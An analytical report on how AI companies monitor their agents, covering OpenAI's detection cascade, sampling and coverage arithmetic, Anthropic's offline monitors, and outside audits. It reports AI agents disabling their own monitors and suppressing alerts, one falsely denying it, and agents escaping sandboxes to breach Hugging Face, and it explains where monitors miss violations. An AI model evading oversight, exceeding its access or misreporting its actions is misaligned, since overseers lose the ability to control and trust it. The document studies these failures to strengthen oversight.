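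Both agents broke limits on what they could do, but their motives are much less clear. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents considered keeping the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". OpenAI thinks the models may not understand why monitoring matters, or may have a particular tendency to evade it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the behaviour could also be what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

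Astra's false denial looks like evidence of concealment, and it is harder to explain as ignorance because the agent had considered whether to keep the monitor. But the denial does not show why the agent removed the monitor. Two cases also cannot establish a tendency, especially when we don't know how many similar tasks ended with the monitor intact.

OpenAI plans to compare the models' behaviour in paired tests, resample their actions from the same point and examine their activations. A useful pair might give an agent the same instructions twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an equally inconvenient program unrelated to safety. Carelessness is the more likely explanation if the agent removes both equally often, while removing the monitor more often would be stronger evidence of a specific tendency to remove safety monitors.

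An extra monitor does not help much if the agent can disable it in the same way, and the agent may answer questions with another false denial. The operator needs evidence that the agent cannot control, such as a separate count of running programs to compare with the list of monitored ones. This count would have revealed Astra's missing monitor, but it might not have revealed Sol's suppressed alerts, because Sol's monitor was still recording. The operator could test the whole process, from detection to alert, by planting a violation that should alert a person. Nuclear inspectors similarly pair devices so that a single act of tampering cannot defeat both.

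OpenAI has also instructed the model that reviews commands in Codex to block attempts to disable monitoring. This adds a second check on the agent, but the reviewing model may interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agent. The company's plan to automatically terminate any work that is not adequately monitored depends less on interpretation, provided that the enforcement system can detect all the work that agents start.

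## Coverage, alerts and human review at AI companies

OpenAI plans to terminate unmonitored work, so it needs to know which work its monitors receive. Someone also has to act on an alarm before the agent does damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described these parts of their monitoring in some detail, mostly after incidents in 2026 exposed gaps.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a cascade of four automated layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

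| Layer | Evidence | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Everything flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious activity |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | Cases that may need a response |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs and other machine records | Alerts for a person |

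OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. An ordinary cascade would not recheck activity that the probes passed, but OpenAI sends a random 5% of it to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

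A single violation that the probes miss has a 5% chance of entering the sample. If they miss 20 independent violations, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It takes 59 missed violations to raise that chance above 95%. If the reviewing model detects 80% of the violations it receives, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to 56%. If all 20 are steps in one session and OpenAI samples whole sessions, they enter together or not at all, so the chance that the sample includes any of them stays at 5%.

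The sample adds little to detection. If the probes catch 80% of violations, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewing model to only 81%. It is more useful for estimating how many violations the probes miss, since ten in the sample would suggest about 200 in the traffic the probes passed. The sample can also reveal a kind of misconduct that no probe was built to detect, if it happens often enough to appear in the sample.

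OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models and its own employees' use of Codex straight to the reviewing model, without using the probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity but doesn't explain whether they miss too much or flag too much. Skipping the probes removes one stage at which a real violation could be missed, but the reviewing model then has to read all of this activity.

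The reviewing model looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when acting, so it can take earlier permissions into account. For work that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its transcript. Turns can be very long. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human message between the model's actions. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

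With checks every 30 minutes, the average time between a violation at a random moment and the next check is 15 minutes. If each check has an independent 80% chance of catching the violation, the average delay before detection rises to about 22 minutes. The checks are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because an explanation that gets past the reviewing model once may do so again half an hour later.

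When the reviewing model flags something, the investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read transcripts from before a compaction, look up what an evaluation was meant to test, and examine the evidence by running code in an isolated environment. Knowing an evaluation's purpose should help it distinguish an authorised practice attack from a real one, which Anthropic's cyber classifiers could not do. OpenAI's security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, while its separate alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.

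For sensitive work, the last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. These records can contradict the agent's account. But the comparison comes so late that it mainly confirms or clears existing suspicions. If an agent's reasoning persuades the reviewing model that nothing is wrong, as Mythos 5's did with Anthropic's offline monitor, the case never reaches the layer that checks the logs. A separate rule that raised an alarm on any unexpected outside connection would avoid this problem.

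### Paging a person and stopping the run

Diario TI reports that only the highest-priority alerts go to OpenAI's security and training teams. This limit keeps staff from getting more alerts than they can handle, but it also means that a monitor can detect a violation and rank it too low for anyone to see in time, as happened in some of OpenAI's sabotage tests with Astra.

In September, OpenAI proposed a stronger response for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, a priority alert would page the person on call and automatically pause the affected run. The agent could do no further harm while that person read the evidence. However, false alarms would become more disruptive because each would interrupt a training run.

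Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the system that OpenAI introduced in November for stopping its research jobs. Each job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system sends a request to terminate the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room is unavailable, the software refuses all requests for output.

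This design doesn't rely on the code of the research job, which researchers change often. It covers research infrastructure, while OpenAI uses other systems to take down models that serve customers. Stopping takes 35 seconds, so most of the delay now comes from the interval between checks and the wait for a decision. OpenAI intends to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but checking more often would help much more.

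### The Hugging Face replay

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had not switched on its misconduct monitors for the evaluation.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That is plausible, since even if the responders had taken ten hours to act, they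 would have had more than 20 hours left.

The replay is still much weaker evidence than live performance. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so its engineers knew what the system had to catch. A replay of one incident doesn't show how many others the monitors would miss. The 30-minute figure also doesn't show how often ordinary evaluations produce a similar alert, and staff who received one every day might not have treated this one as urgent.

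The replay also ended with the alert, so it could not test whether somebody would have opened the alert, believed it and stopped the right job. The recorded agents also could not change their behaviour in response to the monitors, as live agents might. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. A failed replay would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the new system could not catch even a known escape.

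The September escape is better evidence because nobody had arranged it as a test. A model in training reached the live internet through a fault in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reported that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later. The human part of the response worked as well as the automated part. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

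This is still only one success, which OpenAI could report because its monitors caught the escape. An escape they missed would not appear in the same record, so the published cases do not give a detection rate. The live system also failed in October, when Sol suppressed its own monitor's alerts.

### Coverage multiplied by sensitivity

Before the July incident, better monitors would not have helped OpenAI, because they were not running where the incident began. *Coverage*, the share of relevant activity that reaches at least one working monitor, is therefore a separate quantity from sensitivity:

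overall detection = coverage × sensitivity.

If monitors cover 80% of activity and catch 90% of the violations in it, they catch 72% of all violations. At 50% coverage, raising the share they catch from 90% to 99% would increase overall detection by 4.5 percentage points, while raising coverage to 60% instead would add 9.

The share of traffic a company monitors can serve as coverage in the formula only if violations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. Otherwise, coverage has to mean the share of *violations* that reach a monitor. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its traffic, but half of all violations occur in the other 5%. Even a perfect monitor would then catch only half of the violations. This could realistically happen, because a new tool or experimental environment may be less well monitored and more likely to produce unexpected behaviour. An agent that looks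 for unmonitored routes would widen the gap between the share of traffic monitored and the share of violations monitored.

Companies usually report coverage by type of work. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation, and every environment in which the model uses tools. It also monitors most workloads of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) claims coverage of "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. The share of activity covered could be nearly all or much less, depending on how much happens in the other settings.

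CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If violations were spread evenly across all of that activity and the monitors caught 90% of the violations in the activity they covered, they would catch about 68% to 85% of all violations. According to the same article, the two groups also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's production safeguards, which OpenAI says it has since patched, although the groups have not verified this.

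Even when a company has good coverage of internal use, its findings may not apply to its customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, acknowledges that internal use reflects its researchers' work and may not represent other settings. It also notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can't observe what the model would have done without it.

### Sampling at Anthropic

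Anthropic has relied heavily on offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event. Its August 2026 risk report describes two such monitors for internal traffic. In a security analysis of the report, the blog ai.rud.is (2026) reproduces the monitors' sampling rates and presents them as the main finding. One monitor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, examines all outputs with extended reasoning from common agent tools. For some other traffic, the sampling rate is 0.2%.

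At a sampling rate of one in 500, the chance of sampling at least one of 20 independent violations is only 4%. There would have to be about 1,500 violations for that chance to reach 95%. Even a monitor that detects every violation in the sample would miss almost all the violations in the traffic, because most are never sampled.

The same sample can be useful for estimating how often violations happen. A random 0.2% of ten million sessions is 20,000. If perfect reviewers found no violations among them, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to about 1,500 violations in the full ten million, so the sample could support a claim that violations are rare and still miss a serious one.

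Monitoring coverage of evaluations was particularly weak before the incidents became known. Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. For evaluations, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also built a version for reinforcement learning, modified to avoid rewarding models for evading the classifier.

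### Searching the archive

A company that stores transcripts can search them again once it learns what to look for. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own escape, and found three incidents the next day. Anthropic reported that the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without the transcripts, the incidents might have remained unknown.

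That first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic was in a hurry and used AI agents to search for the relevant material, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The first scan could not have found that incident, however accurately it judged each transcript, because it did not include that set.

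Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many other evaluations, training environments and logs from subordinate agents. Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. This left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

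The wider search makes it much less likely that another incident of the same kind occurred. But finding four known incidents is a small test of sensitivity, because a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also designed the search around internet access, so the result supports a claim about intrusions over the internet rather than about non-compliance in general. The search could easily miss an agent that exceeded its authority inside the company's own network, or one whose transcript contained no recognisable address.

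### A classifier that was not running

A company can also believe that it has full coverage when it doesn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

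The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the platforms didn't keep the logs that could have revealed the problem. A count of alarms from these platforms would have been zero, the same as if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

These classifiers look for misuse by people rather than violations by the model, but any monitor can fail this way. Anthropic's February risk report omitted the feedback platforms from the sources of risk it considered. If a company calculates coverage from a list of known systems, the figure can be 100% even when the list is incomplete. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with Iraq's declarations before 1991. To find gaps, a company can compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers scored. It can also send harmless test cases through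 every route and check that each one produces an alarm.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

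This is reasonable evidence about the 62, since staff read them all. The 30 are less informative, because concerning conversations could still make up nearly a tenth of the 378. The largest uncertainty is about the transcripts Sonnet 5 did not flag. The Next Web mentions no random sample of those, so the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised nearly all the dangerous conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought, and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

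### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Real violations are rare, so most alerts are false, and reviewers need time to recognise the few that matter. If monitors send 120 alerts a day to a team that can review 100, the backlog after 30 days is 600, and a new alert waits six days. When a team already has a backlog, adding another monitor can slow the response to a serious violation, even if the monitor is accurate.

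Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn. The monitors flag environments that are broken or that reward cheating, and a person then has to decide whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them.

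Some reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers are more likely to make this mistake when real problems are rare, because after clearing many false alarms they may reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too.

The calculation should therefore include human review. If monitors cover 90% of violations and flag 90% of those, and reviewers act on 80% of the real alerts, the company responds to about 65% of violations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). Automated investigators can reduce reviewers' workload by clearing false alarms first. But each additional filter may also discard real cases, and three filters in a row that each keep 90% of real cases would keep only about 73% overall.

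### Delay

The published cases vary enormously in how long it took for a company to notice a problem.

| Case | Time before the company noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September escape | Up to 15 minutes | A person began the review three minutes later |
| Contractors' misuse of an Anthropic access key | Several weeks | Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes |
| Early Opus 4.6 incident | About seven months | Anthropic notified those affected and widened its search |
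| Biology classifiers not running | About eleven months | Anthropic searched the stored transcripts |

In the access-key case, a few contractors used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, for work outside their assignments. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and then responded quickly. Most of the delay came before the tip, so a faster response team would have made almost no difference.

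In August OpenAI described a system designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. If the 30 minutes start at detection, the target doesn't limit how long the activity can go undetected. The replay and the September case are more useful because their timing starts at the escape.

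The delay a company can accept depends on how fast the harm occurs. A thirty-minute delay would have been short enough in the Hugging Face incident, where the damage happened over more than a day, but an agent can delete a database or publish private data in seconds. An operator has to block such actions before they run. Offline review is still useful for finding patterns across sessions and for correcting the next model.

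Longer tasks can also increase the delay because people stop looking at the work itself. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the August report, argues that people increasingly verify long tasks through progress scores, passing tests and summaries written by the model. These can all look fine while something is going wrong. The agent can also influence some of them, so glancing at a dashboard is a poor substitute for reading a sample of the transcripts.

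### Who can check the figures

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found published information from only Anthropic and OpenAI about their offline monitoring. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those cases pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That would be strong evidence only if employees also notice subtle violations.

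GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, and the share of simulated attacks that reach human review. Outsiders could multiply the two to estimate roughly what share of violations a person would see, if the simulated attacks resemble real violations and violations are no more common in unmonitored outputs. Companies could publish both figures without revealing how to evade their monitors.

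Voluntary disclosure has still revealed a lot of unflattering information. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the August report moderately good news overall, assuming Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst. Outsiders cannot easily test that assumption. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to look for misrepresentations and omissions in the draft. In 24 minutes, it wrote that the report was largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. The criticism, which Anthropic published, shows that even a reviewer built by the company can find fault, but Mythos 5 is also one of the models whose safety the report assesses. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could demand an outside audit but had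 not done so.

The METR and Redwood Research review went further, because each organisation sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI with access to its code and documents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page results, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose anything it removed. They assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July, so their findings neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's claims about the expanded October system.

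Later reviewers will need records that nobody has altered. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where neither an agent nor an employee can edit them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployed systems.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a broader arrangement from November, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. It will also see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, which can show how well OpenAI handled the alarms it received. To estimate what the monitors missed, the evaluators would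 also need a random sample of unflagged activity, drawn from a list of all running work compiled independently of the monitoring system.
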